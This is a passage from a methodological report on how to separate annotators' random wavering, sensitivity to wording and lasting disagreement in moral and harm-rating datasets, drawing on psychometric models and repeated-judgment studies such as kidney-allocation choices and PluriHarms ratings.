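Suppose a researcher asks everyone again but shows each person the same wording as before. In the population with 40 wording-led annotators, 20 always see wording A and say yes, and 20 always see wording B and say no. Together with the steady annotators, this makes 50 people who always say yes and 50 who always say no. The researcher finds perfect self-agreement, mistakes all of the frame dependence for differences between people, and estimates the between-person part of the variance at 0.25 instead of 0.15.

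Giving everybody wording A doesn't solve this. Seventy people then say yes every time and 30 say no every time. The variance is 0.21, and again all of it appears to come from differences between people.

The psychometrician Robert Brennan calls this "the problem of one". In *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (2017), he discusses tests in which every student writes an essay on the same prompt. Examiners want to know how well each student writes in general, but the scores also reflect how well the prompt suits that student, and examiners can't separate the two with only one prompt. This makes the test seem more reliable than it is.

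Brennan stresses that neither larger samples nor more studies with the same flaw help. He describes organisations that defend their essay scoring by citing high correlations between two raters across many analyses. If each analysis uses only one prompt, every correlation is too high for the same reason, and averaging them does not remove the error. Ten moral datasets with one fixed wording each would have the same weakness, even if self-agreement were high in all ten. Brennan's solution is an additional study, which can be smaller, in which the same people respond to at least two prompts.

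### A measurement model for labels

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, bring this kind of reasoning to annotation. They begin with tasks that have a correct answer, where the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on a sum:

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Labels are usually categories, so they treat the sum as an underlying tendency to give the correct label, and a standard formula turns it into a probability. For value-laden tasks, they let each annotator have a truth of her own, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. The full model is:

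Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

The function f stands for the process that turns all of this into a label. The examples in the table come from a task in which annotators decide whether a remark is offensive.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The item's shared meaning | What annotators in general take the remark to be |
| δᵢⱼ | The annotator's lasting departure from it | One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |
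| βⱼ | The item's difficulty or ambiguity | Without context, nobody can judge "Oh, that's just perfect" consistently |
| ρᵢ | The annotator's general tendency | Someone who considers sarcasm offensive regularly fails to notice it |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Situational noise | A tired annotator gives a label she would not give on another day |

Unlike generalizability theory alone, the model separates what annotators believe from how reliably they express it. A person who misses sarcasm will give the same label every time, but Chew and colleagues still count it as an error because it does not match her own standard.

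Of these terms, δᵢⱼ comes closest to standing disagreement and σᵢⱼₜ to random wavering. Their subscripts differ only in t. If each annotator labels each item once, t has only one value, and the two terms merge just as the interaction and the error do in Verhelst's model. The shared meaning μⱼ and the difficulty βⱼ also have the same subscript, so separating them requires an outside standard of the right answer. A consensus label can serve as that standard for factual questions, but for Dana's lie it would only be the majority's opinion.

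The model has no term for the frame either. If the wording changes between occasions, its effect will look like situational noise, and if each annotator sees only one wording, it will look like part of her personal truth. Chew and colleagues say they left out instructions and environment, among other things, and suggest adding order effects in future work.

They fitted one version of their model to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, treating an annotator's later verdict on her own label as her personal truth. This gives one observation per annotator and item, so they drop σᵢⱼₜ. They explain that the remaining variation then mixes instability in a person's interpretation with situational factors at the time of the check. They also warn that the components can be confounded in any dataset with few annotators, few repeats or little overlap between the items people label.

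Chew and colleagues also say researchers can apply a simplified version to any dataset with several annotators, even without repeats, to divide the variance between items and annotators. They are correct, but this version measures only leniency and the average verdict on each item. It leaves δᵢⱼ, the term perspectivist researchers most need to estimate, in the residual.

### What agreement statistics measure

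In the population of 30 steady yes, 30 steady no and 40 wording-led annotators, two different people give the same answer half the time. If a researcher asks each person twice and draws the wording at random each time, the 60 steady people always repeat their answer, and the other 40 repeat theirs only if they get the same wording again, which happens half the time. Average self-agreement is therefore 80%.

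In general, two different people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a person disagrees with herself with an average probability of 2E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. The difference is twice Var(pᵢ). Here it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is twice 0.15. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same relation, but they code answers as +1 and −1. Their measure of persistent disagreement is therefore four times Var(pᵢ), and the difference is half of that measure.

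A team that compares only different people knows the 0.5 and has no way to calculate the 0.2. Two popular statistics, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, adjust for the agreement one would expect by chance, but they don't supply the missing number. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that counted 22 published measures of this kind, many of them mathematically equivalent. The two formulas are:

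kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed agreement usually comes from pairs of labels that different people gave to the same item. If annotators come from a large pool, how often these labels match depends only on the share of people who say yes to each item. Expected agreement depends only on how common each answer is in the whole dataset. Neither figure shows whether a person would repeat her answer. When researchers compute kappa for two particular annotators over many items, a low value can likewise mean that the annotators hold different views or that at least one of them is erratic.

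Suppose that 90% of people say yes to half the items in a dataset and 10% say yes to the other half. Two people then disagree 18% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Alpha would have this value if a tenth of the annotators firmly held the minority view on each item, and self-agreement would then be 100%. But alpha would also be 0.64 if every annotator gave the less common answer one time in ten, and self-agreement would then be 82%.

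High agreement between annotators is more informative than low agreement. The within-person part of the variance can't be larger than the total, so on average people can't disagree with themselves more often than they disagree with one another. If annotators who each see a randomly chosen frame agree 95% of the time, their average self-agreement under the same conditions must be at least 95%. If everyone saw the same frame, this bound doesn't apply to other frames. The bound is also weak on an evenly split item, where average self-agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

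## How often people contradict their own moral judgments

Few researchers have asked people the same moral questions more than once. Their results suggest that people usually repeat their answers, but contradict themselves on divisive questions often enough to produce a sizeable part of the split in answers.

### The same dilemma a week later

Psychologists often study moral judgment with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one death to prevent several. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In one experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six such dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. They answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it".

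In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an average of 49% of people changed their rating of a dilemma when they saw it again a week later. About half of these changes stayed on the same side of the scale. But 14% of all people crossed the midpoint, rejecting an act they had endorsed or the reverse, and the remaining changes were onto or off the midpoint. The share who crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, which the paper cites as evidence that moral judgments can be unstable. The experimenters kept each person's dilemmas in the same order and changed only the characters' names, so these reversals look like random wavering rather than frame dependence.

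The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly. Psychologists often accept 0.70 as adequate for a questionnaire, and published figures for other moral questionnaires run from 0.44 to 0.82, so these dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. Even so, if a researcher used one such dilemma to sort people by whether they would sacrifice one life to save five, about one person in seven would switch groups when asked again a week later.

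After another week, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time. The odds of reversing a verdict between the second and third sessions were about five times higher for those who had already reversed between the first and second. If the first reversals had been made for good reasons, people should mostly have kept their new verdicts. Only 16% of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about the scenarios or discussing them, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Some people apparently did reconsider, but most of the instability looks like wavering by people who had not settled on an answer.

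### Choosing who gets a kidney

Developers who want an AI system to follow people's moral views often ask people to choose between two options. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people make such choices consistently. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and asked them which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks.

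In the larger of their two studies, each patient had five features: years of life the transplant would add, number of elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours of work per week after the operation, and level of obesity. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so a participant could see the same two patients up to 20 times across sessions. The researchers kept the wording the same but randomly swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features, which made the repeats harder to notice.

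A participant's stability on a repeated comparison is the share of times they chose the patient they usually favoured. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% on the three uncontroversial comparisons, where nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On the three controversial ones it was between 86% and 88%, so 12–14% of choices went against the participant's own usual choice. The smaller study had only one controversial comparison, on which 10% of choices did so. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, but its results support 10–14%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study chose the same patient every time on all six comparisons.

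Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one comparison, compared with 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice.

The stability scores also make people look steadier than they are. Nobody can score below 50%, and someone who chose all 20 answers by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one answer would usually come up more often by luck. On the controversial comparisons, the chance that two answers from the same person will conflict is between 17% and 20%, which is higher than the 12–14% figure because either answer might be the unusual one.

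### How much of the split is wavering

The averages and standard deviations that Boerstler and colleagues report are enough to estimate the within-person share of the variance on a divisive moral question. Boerstler and colleagues do not calculate this share, so the estimate here is this report's own.

Let s be one participant's stability on a comparison. The variance of that person's choices is s(1 − s), whichever patient he or she prefers. If m is the average of s over participants and d is its standard deviation, the average within-person variance is:

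m(1 − m) − d²

On the first controversial comparison, m is 0.858 and d is 0.141, so the within-person variance is 0.102. Participants chose patient A 63.2% of the time, so the total variance, p(1 − p), is 0.233. The within-person share is therefore 0.102/0.233, or 44%.

| Controversial comparison | Choices for patient A | Average stability (standard deviation) | Within-person variance | Total variance | Within-person share |
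|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) | 0.102 | 0.233 | 44% |
| Second | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) | 0.097 | 0.249 | 39% |
| Third | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) | 0.085 | 0.202 | 42% |

So about two-fifths of the variance came from people departing from their own usual choice, and about three-fifths from lasting differences between people. A group of 100 annotators would produce roughly this split if 30 always chose one patient, 30 always chose the other, and 40 chose at random. On the second comparison, two different participants would choose the same patient about half the time, while one participant asked twice would choose the same patient both times about 81% of the time.

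On each controversial comparison, fewer than half of the real participants always chose the same patient, and a handful chose each patient about equally often. Many others clearly favoured one patient but occasionally chose the other. Treating the whole split as noise would discard real disagreement, but a model that treated every choice as a settled view would be wrong about many participants.

The estimate is rough. The percentages for patient A count choices, not people, so participants who completed more sessions influence them more. This probably matters little, because p(1 − p) changes slowly when p is near a half. Each participant saw each comparison only about 10 to 20 times, which lowers the estimated within-person variance by roughly 5–10% and makes people look slightly too consistent. But the within-person variance also includes any lasting changes of mind during the two weeks,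 which are not wavering.

Only the order of presentation varied. The 39–44% figure therefore includes random wavering and any effect of which patient or feature came first, but it does not show how many people would have chosen differently if the researchers had reworded the question. The sample was also small and mostly American, and 30 of the 82 people recruited answered too few questions to be included. People who stay for two weeks of kidney questions may be more conscientious than most annotators.

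In one uncontroversial comparison, 99.2% of all choices went to the same patient, and average stability was 99.0%. If even a few participants had steadily preferred the other patient, overall agreement would have been lower than stability. The rare dissenting choices must therefore have come almost entirely from people who usually agreed with everybody else. If each participant had answered only once, those choices would have seemed to come from a tiny minority with its own view.

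### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most when the choice between two patients seemed close to them. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, using a model in which people add up the weighted features and tend to choose the patient with the higher total. The closer the two totals were on a controversial comparison, the less consistent the participant's answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

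They point out that such a person may be indifferent between the options. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, so her labels can change without any change in her values. Sartori's lasting concern for both need and effort could likewise have led him to either answer about guaranteed incomes.

This analysis is partly circular because the weights came from all of a participant's choices, including those on the repeated comparisons. Erratic choices on a comparison would bring its two totals closer, making it look like a close call. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this by estimating the weights only from comparisons that did not repeat. They again found that people were less consistent on close calls.

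Their study was also much larger, with 1,410 participants, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The patients now had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice per session, again with the sides and features reordered. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest comparisons, while the features were split four against four in the two hardest.

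Average instability (the share of choices that went against a person's own usual choice) ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons. People were steadiest on the two comparisons with the fewest trade-offs. Someone choosing at random over six repeats, the number seen in three sessions, would average only about 34% instability, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. An average of 20% is more than halfway from perfect steadiness to random choice.

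Keswani and colleagues also measured "model stability", which uses all 60 answers from a session instead of just the repeats. They trained a simple statistical model on each session's answers, used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices on 10,000 random comparisons, and counted how often the two models' predictions matched. They corrected this figure for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

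A low value could mean that the participant started weighing the features differently, or that 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues had already shown the effect of having few answers by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models trained on different sessions from these simulated participants still agreed on only 88.6% of comparisons. For real participants the figure was 79.6%, so only about nine points of the shortfall from full agreement can come from the people.

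Boerstler and colleagues found that models of two different participants agreed 73.4% of the time, which they considered surprisingly close to the 79.6% agreement between models of the same participant from different sessions. But they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person on one session each. The extra data made the models of different people more precise, which probably raised the agreement between them and made people look more alike than they are.

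In the larger study, model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Having too few answers would make the models imprecise regardless of the gap, so this decline is some evidence that people's priorities drifted. But the drift was weak, and the study covered less than two weeks.

### What instability does to predictions

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on both measures. This put 147 people with steady answers and steady models in one group, and 153 people for whom both were unsteady in another. When they trained a neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices left out of training, its error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors for every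 group.

Some of the gap is unavoidable. If a participant chooses patient A 80% of the time on some comparison, the best prediction is A, which will be wrong one time in five. Even a perfect model of this participant's priorities would be wrong that often, so a higher error rate does not show that the model learned the wrong values.

For the unsteady group, models trained on the first session made more errors the further they had to predict into later sessions. The same happened with models trained on the third and fourth sessions, though the trend for the second fell just short of significance. If these people had only been answering at random on close calls, errors should have been as common in earlier sessions as in later ones, so some of them seem to have changed how they decided.

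Members of the steady group also changed over the sessions, relying more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they might have become tired and taken a shortcut, or that they worked out what they cared about by making the choices. The choices look the same under either explanation, but a developer would presumably want to follow the later answers if the participants had learned something and the earlier ones if they were just tired.

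### Two versions of a question, one person

None of these studies varied the wording. Most experiments that do vary it show each version to a different group, so opposite switches can cancel out in the averages, as they can in Demaree-Cotton's estimates. To count how many people switch, researchers have to show both versions to the same people.

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment with 1,313 participants. Each participant judged, on a six-point scale, five pairs of cases that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent. Participants gave the two cases different answers in 62% of the pairs.

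The 62% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a difference of one point was enough to count. When the two answers differed, the gap averaged about 1.7 points, so many participants may have given the same verdict with different degrees of conviction. The figure also includes random wavering. In the trolley-type dilemmas, 49% of ratings changed over a week even though the text stayed almost the same. The scales, cases and intervals differ too much to subtract one percentage from the other, but the comparison suggests that differences between the cases caused only part of the inconsistency.

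The researchers then had everyone answer again in one of three settings. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23% among participants who saw the cases on separate screens, as before, and by 38% among those who saw both cases of a pair on one screen. It fell by 48% in a third group, who also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. Showing the cases together clearly helped, but the further gain from the prompt about earlier answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Participants fully resolved about half of their inconsistencies with or without that prompt.

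Even the people who saw the cases separately became more consistent: their total gap over five pairs fell from 5.11 to 3.68 points. Random wavering alone would have left the average gap about the same. These people may have thought harder the second time, or remembered their answers and wanted to look consistent.

We cannot tell from these results whether participants had made errors or had no settled view, since either kind of person could become consistent on seeing both cases. When the cases appeared together without a prompt, participants left 25% of their inconsistencies unchanged. Some may have thought the cases really differed. Others may not have noticed or cared, since the researchers found that people sometimes openly recognised an inconsistency and still did not remove it.

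### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing data. One source was the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system are, from 0 to 100. They found similar requests with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This gave them seven pairs of requests and 673 cases in which one annotator had rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of those cases, or 36%.

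This rate overstates how often annotators contradicted themselves. The researchers say that four of the seven pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, for example, one request asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, while the other asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 cases the annotator's rating was more than 15 points higher for the request that the researchers considered worse. In these cases the annotator noticed a real difference, and without them the rate is about 20%.

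The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only the wording differed. On these, 71% of annotators' ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

| Pair | Average rating of first version | Average rating of second version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
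| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Comparing averages can hide instability, as it does for the requests about the app. The two versions have almost identical average ratings, so an experiment that showed each version to a different group would probably have found no framing effect. Yet more than a fifth of annotators rated the two versions over 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out in the averages because they went in opposite directions.

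It is less clear that the wording caused these differences. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it can't show how far apart two ratings of the same request would have been. The Goldman Sachs pair can't serve as a baseline because nearly everyone considers those requests harmless, and ratings close to zero have little room to vary.

The wordings may not be equivalent either. One reactor request is for steps to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and the other is for a plan to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. An annotator might reasonably think that suppressing the shutdown is more dangerous, or that maximising power sounds more like a legitimate goal. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. There are only three such pairs, so a different judgment about one would change the overall rate considerably.

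### Repeated ratings in PRISM

In PRISM, where participants rated chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues used stricter matching and found 683 pairs. The same annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). But the researchers also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs.

Both figures could describe the same pairs, because every pair has equal weight in the 20%, while every annotator has equal weight in the median. For example, if one annotator is inconsistent on 9 of 90 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5, the pooled rate is 15% and the median is 60%.

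But that is probably not the explanation here. In earlier drafts, Ghafouri and colleagues reported that only about 27% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that is true of the 683 pairs, the median annotator's rate should be zero. The paper's appendix describes a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Of these, 55% are inconsistent, and nearly every annotator has at least one inconsistent pair. The 56% most likely comes from this larger pool, although the paper presents it beside the count of 683.

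The larger pool may also include many pairs whose ratings nobody would expect to match. If the researchers selected pairs only by prompt similarity, the pool would contain different models' replies to the same prompt. PRISM asked participants to rate those replies to learn which they preferred, so an annotator who gave a good reply 90 and a bad one 40 would count as inconsistent.

This problem is milder for the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller count. Almost all of them share an identical prompt, but only 65 also have an identical reply, and only 44 have two replies from the same model. Those 44 are the closest thing in PRISM to a repeated question. In one case, an annotator rated the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

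The 44 cases do not give a rate of self-contradiction, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having different scores and do not say how many exact repeats received similar scores. Little time may also have passed between the ratings. If the two replies in a later turn of a conversation were identical, the annotator would have rated them on the same screen, moments apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand into the four types of their taxonomy and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might have sorted some cases differently. Most of the cases have little bearing on morality. Eighteen were generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks, eight were factual, and only four concerned ethical or political values.

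## Study designs and estimators that separate wavering from disagreement

A researcher can't separate wavering from disagreement with only one answer per person, so she must either collect more answers or make assumptions about the ones she has. Collecting more answers takes more time and money, but several of the assumptions would lead her to misclassify people who hold unusual views.

### Asking the same question again

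The most direct method is to ask people the same question again later. Two answers per person are enough to estimate the within-person variance, which is half the rate at which people change their answers. If 100 people answer twice and 20 of them change their answer, the estimate is 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

This figure is easier to interpret alongside agreement between annotators. Dividing the rate at which people contradict themselves by the rate at which two different people contradict each other gives the within-person share of the variance. On the second kidney comparison, 19% divided by 50% gives about two-fifths. A ratio near 0 suggests lasting disagreement between people, while a ratio near 1 suggests wavering. When nearly everyone agrees, both rates are small and the ratio is unreliable.

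*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) cites *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025) for the point that self-agreement helps to separate inconsistency from real label variation. In Shvets's study, one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The reader did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the reader had designed the labelling scheme. Shvets shows that low self-agreement need not mean random answers, because in two of the myths the reader tended to start the same function one step earlier or later than before.

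This is a single reader doing a task that has little to do with morality, but something similar could happen with moral labels. An annotator might always rank a set of lies in the same order, from most to least forgivable, while her cutoff for "acceptable" moves from week to week. Her yes-or-no answers would look erratic, and only ratings on a finer scale would show that her ranking was stable.

The interval between sessions can also be too short, so that people repeat answers they remember and self-agreement is too high. If it is too long, some people will have changed their minds. A researcher can randomly assign people to different intervals, such as a week and a month. Fading memory and changes of mind both lower self-agreement over time, so if self-agreement is the same after a month as after a week, neither had much effect in between.

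### Several wordings for each person

Repeating a question in the same wording can't detect frame dependence. In a crossed design, every annotator answers under every wording. In the full version with two wordings, each annotator answers each item twice under each wording, for a total of four answers per person and item.

The researcher then calculates two rates. Let S be how often a person's two answers to the same wording conflict, and D how often her answers to different wordings conflict. In the notation of the variance identity, where wᵢ is random wavering and vᵢ is frame dependence:

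E[wᵢ] = S/2

E[vᵢ] = (D − S)/4

The between-person part is the rest of p(1 − p). D is divided by 4 because a person whose answers depend only on the wording always gives conflicting answers across wordings (D = 1), but the variance of those answers is only 0.25.

| Population | S | D | Random wavering | Frame dependence | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steady camps of 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
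| 100 coin-tossers | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 steady yes, 30 steady no, 40 wording-led | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 30 steady yes, 30 steady no, 20 wording-led, 20 coin-tossers | 10% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Opposite leanings can't cancel out here, because the design counts conflicts within each person and ignores their direction.

Asking each annotator each wording only once halves the number of answers to collect but gives only D. In the population with 40 wording-led annotators, the researcher would find that 40% of people gave conflicting answers, but not how many would have done so even if the wording had stayed the same. The same data could come from a population in which half of the annotators accept Dana's lie 40% of the time under wording A and never under wording B, while the other half always accept it under A and accept it 60% of the time under B. Nobody in that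 population is steady under both wordings, and the between-person part is 0.09 instead of 0.15.

People who see both wordings may also try to be consistent, as some participants in the experiment with paired moral cases perhaps did. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, warn that the order in which people see two frames can affect what they choose. Leaving days between the wordings and mixing in other items should help.

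Randomising the order in which annotators read A and B lets the researcher check whether the first answer affects the second. In the population with 40 wording-led annotators, 30% accept the lie under B if they read B first. Suppose half of the wording-led annotators who read A first stick with yes to be consistent. Then 50% of the people who read B second would accept the lie under B, and the 20-point gap would reveal the effect. The researcher could still use everyone's first answer.

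### One answer each, with the wording recorded

Those first answers are all that Goldin and Reck's own method needs. They developed it for economic choices, such as whether employees join a pension plan when the employer enrols them by default and when it doesn't. The method rests on four assumptions, which in annotation terms are:

1. An annotator's real view doesn't depend on the wording.
2. The researcher assigns wordings at random, or in some way that is unrelated to how people would answer.
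3. An annotator who would give the same answer under both wordings is giving her real view.
4. When the wording changes people's answers, it changes them all in the same direction.

Suppose 70% of annotators who read wording A say yes and 30% of those who read wording B say yes, so A favours yes. By the fourth assumption, anyone who says yes under B would also say yes under A. The annotators who read B are a random sample, so 30% of the whole population would say yes under either wording. By the same reasoning, the 30% who say no under A would also say no under B. So 60% of the population is steady, half of the steady people say yes, and the remaining 40% of the population switches with the wording.

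In general, if a is the share who say yes under the wording that favours yes and b is the share who say yes under the other:

share who are steady = b + (1 − a)

share of steady people who say yes = b / (b + 1 − a)

Without the fourth assumption, some people may react against the wording, saying no under A and yes under B. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. If d is their share of the population, they are included in both the 30% who say yes under B and the 30% who say no under A, so 0.3 − d say yes under both wordings and 0.3 − d say no under both. The remaining 0.4 + 2d switch. Since d can be anything from 0 to 0.3, the share who switch can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. At the upper end, 70% of people say yes only under A and 30% say yes only under B.

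The range is sometimes narrower. Section two's example had 80 annotators who always accept an act and 20 who follow the wording. All 100 accept it under the favourable wording, and 80 accept it under the other. Nobody rejects the act under the favourable wording, so there can't be any frame-defiers, and the fourth assumption holds automatically. The method correctly finds that 80% of annotators are steady and that all of these accept the act, so the apparent 10% dissent in the soft label disappears. Goldin and Reck's bounds are most useful when one wording produces near-unanimity, and least useful when the two wordings produce mirror-image splits such as 70/30 and 30/70.

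Random wavering is a more serious problem for moral data, because the method treats each person's answer under each wording as fixed. In the population with 20 wording-led annotators and 20 coin-tossers, 60% say yes under A and 40% under B. The formula separates out the wording-led annotators but counts the coin-tossers as people who steadily answer yes or steadily answer no, so it gives 80% steady when the true figure is 60%.

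#### When moral wordings push people in different directions

The fourth assumption is plausible for pension defaults, since few people would leave a plan just because their employer had put them in it. It is less plausible for moral wordings. An annotator who cares about results may judge Dana more leniently after reading "Dana spared her friend's feelings", while another may take the phrase for an excuse and judge her more harshly. If the researcher changes "Dana" to "you", some people will go easier on themselves and others will hold themselves to a higher standard. If the researcher reorders the options, some people may favour whichever comes first and others whichever comes last.

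A wording strong enough to push everyone the same way, perhaps one that stresses how upset the friend would have been, probably works by giving people a reason. The first assumption then fails, because their views may properly depend on that reason.

The third assumption fails if both wordings share a slant. Wordings A and B both call Dana's statement a lie. An annotator who says no to both might accept it as a "white lie", in which case her answers are steady only across the wordings the researcher tested. In a similar example from Goldin and Reck, people are too impatient whichever option is the default, so their consistent choices don't show what they would prefer.

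Even if all four assumptions hold, the preferences of the people who switch remain unknown, so the 70/30 data imply only that between 30% and 70% of the whole population favours yes. Goldin and Reck point out that anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth counting can consider only the steady group. Others have to extrapolate, for instance from steady people with the same education. The result can be wrong if those steady people differ from the people who switch. In the pension data, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

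They also suggest randomly making some people easier to sway, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Comparing their answers with those of an undistracted group then shows what people who become inconsistent when distracted prefer. This assumes that the distraction doesn't change their preferences, which is doubtful for moral questions if people form their verdicts partly by thinking the questions through.

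The basic method costs almost nothing. The researcher writes a second wording for each item and stores which one each annotator saw.

### Asking annotators to check their own labels

Another option is to show annotators their old labels and ask whether they stand by them. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. For each item, four annotators judged whether one statement made a second one true, made it false or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence explaining each choice, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people read everyone's explanations for each item, with names removed, and said whether each explanation made sense for its label.

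Annotators upheld 89% of their own label-explanation pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it, and 38% of the items had at least one such label. Removing the rejected pairs raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the original disagreement came from labels that annotators no longer defended. Much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item.

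In one pair of statements, the first says a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator judged the second statement false because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". The annotator later rejected this reasoning, but two colleagues accepted it.

For moral items, this procedure would be good at finding slips but is less suited to finding wavering. An annotator may approve her old answer because its explanation makes sense to her, even if she would choose differently today. Sartori, who was torn over guaranteed incomes, would probably have approved whichever answer he had given. A rejection is also ambiguous, because the annotator may have noticed a mistake or a colleague's explanation may have persuaded her. The first round took each annotator about 26 hours, and the review added about 15.

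#### What the measurement model found

Chew and colleagues fitted their measurement model to these data. In one version, the outcome was whether an annotator later rejected her own label. The rejection rate varied greatly between annotators, with a standard deviation of 1.19 on the log-odds scale, but hardly varied between items (0.05). A typical annotator rejected about 7% of her own labels, compared with about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above that and about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below.

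This is evidence of stable differences between annotators, though four people are too few to show how large such differences usually are. It is also evidence of how readily people reject their own work. A strict self-critic and someone with shifting opinions could both have high rates, even if their views on the items matched everyone else's.

Chew and colleagues also found that the odds of annotators rejecting their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous items, and they suggest that people saw their ambiguous decisions as coherent. But they define an item as ambiguous if annotators judged more than one label valid. Someone who stands by a minority label therefore helps make that item ambiguous, so the definition probably produces some of this result.

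Another version of the model predicts whether each annotator accepted each explanation, including her own. The standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between pairings of judge and writer. Chew and colleagues read the last figure as a sign that some annotators interpret items in similar ways. However, in four of the sixteen pairings, an annotator is judging her own explanations. If people tend to favour their own explanations, that alone would create some variation between pairings.

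They conclude that the data fit a separate truth for each annotator better than a single shared one, but by their own criteria the support is mixed. They say that if each annotator has a separate truth, differences between writers and between pairings should be much larger than differences between items. But the variances were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairings and 0.94 for items.

They also report situational noise, based on variation between two "trials" that both come from the same answer. One trial records whether the label matched the consensus, and the other also considers whether the annotator still accepted her explanation. The variation between them can't show what she would have answered on another day.

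### Estimating how often labels flip

Many crowdsourced datasets already contain repeated questions, because researchers use them to catch inattentive workers. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use these repeats to estimate how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. They define a person's primary label for an item as the one she would give most often if she labelled it many times, attentively and without remembering her earlier answers.

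The first step is to estimate p_flip, the chance that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. On a yes-or-no question, a person contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers has flipped. If r is the rate of self-contradiction:

r = 2p_flip(1 − p_flip)

p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

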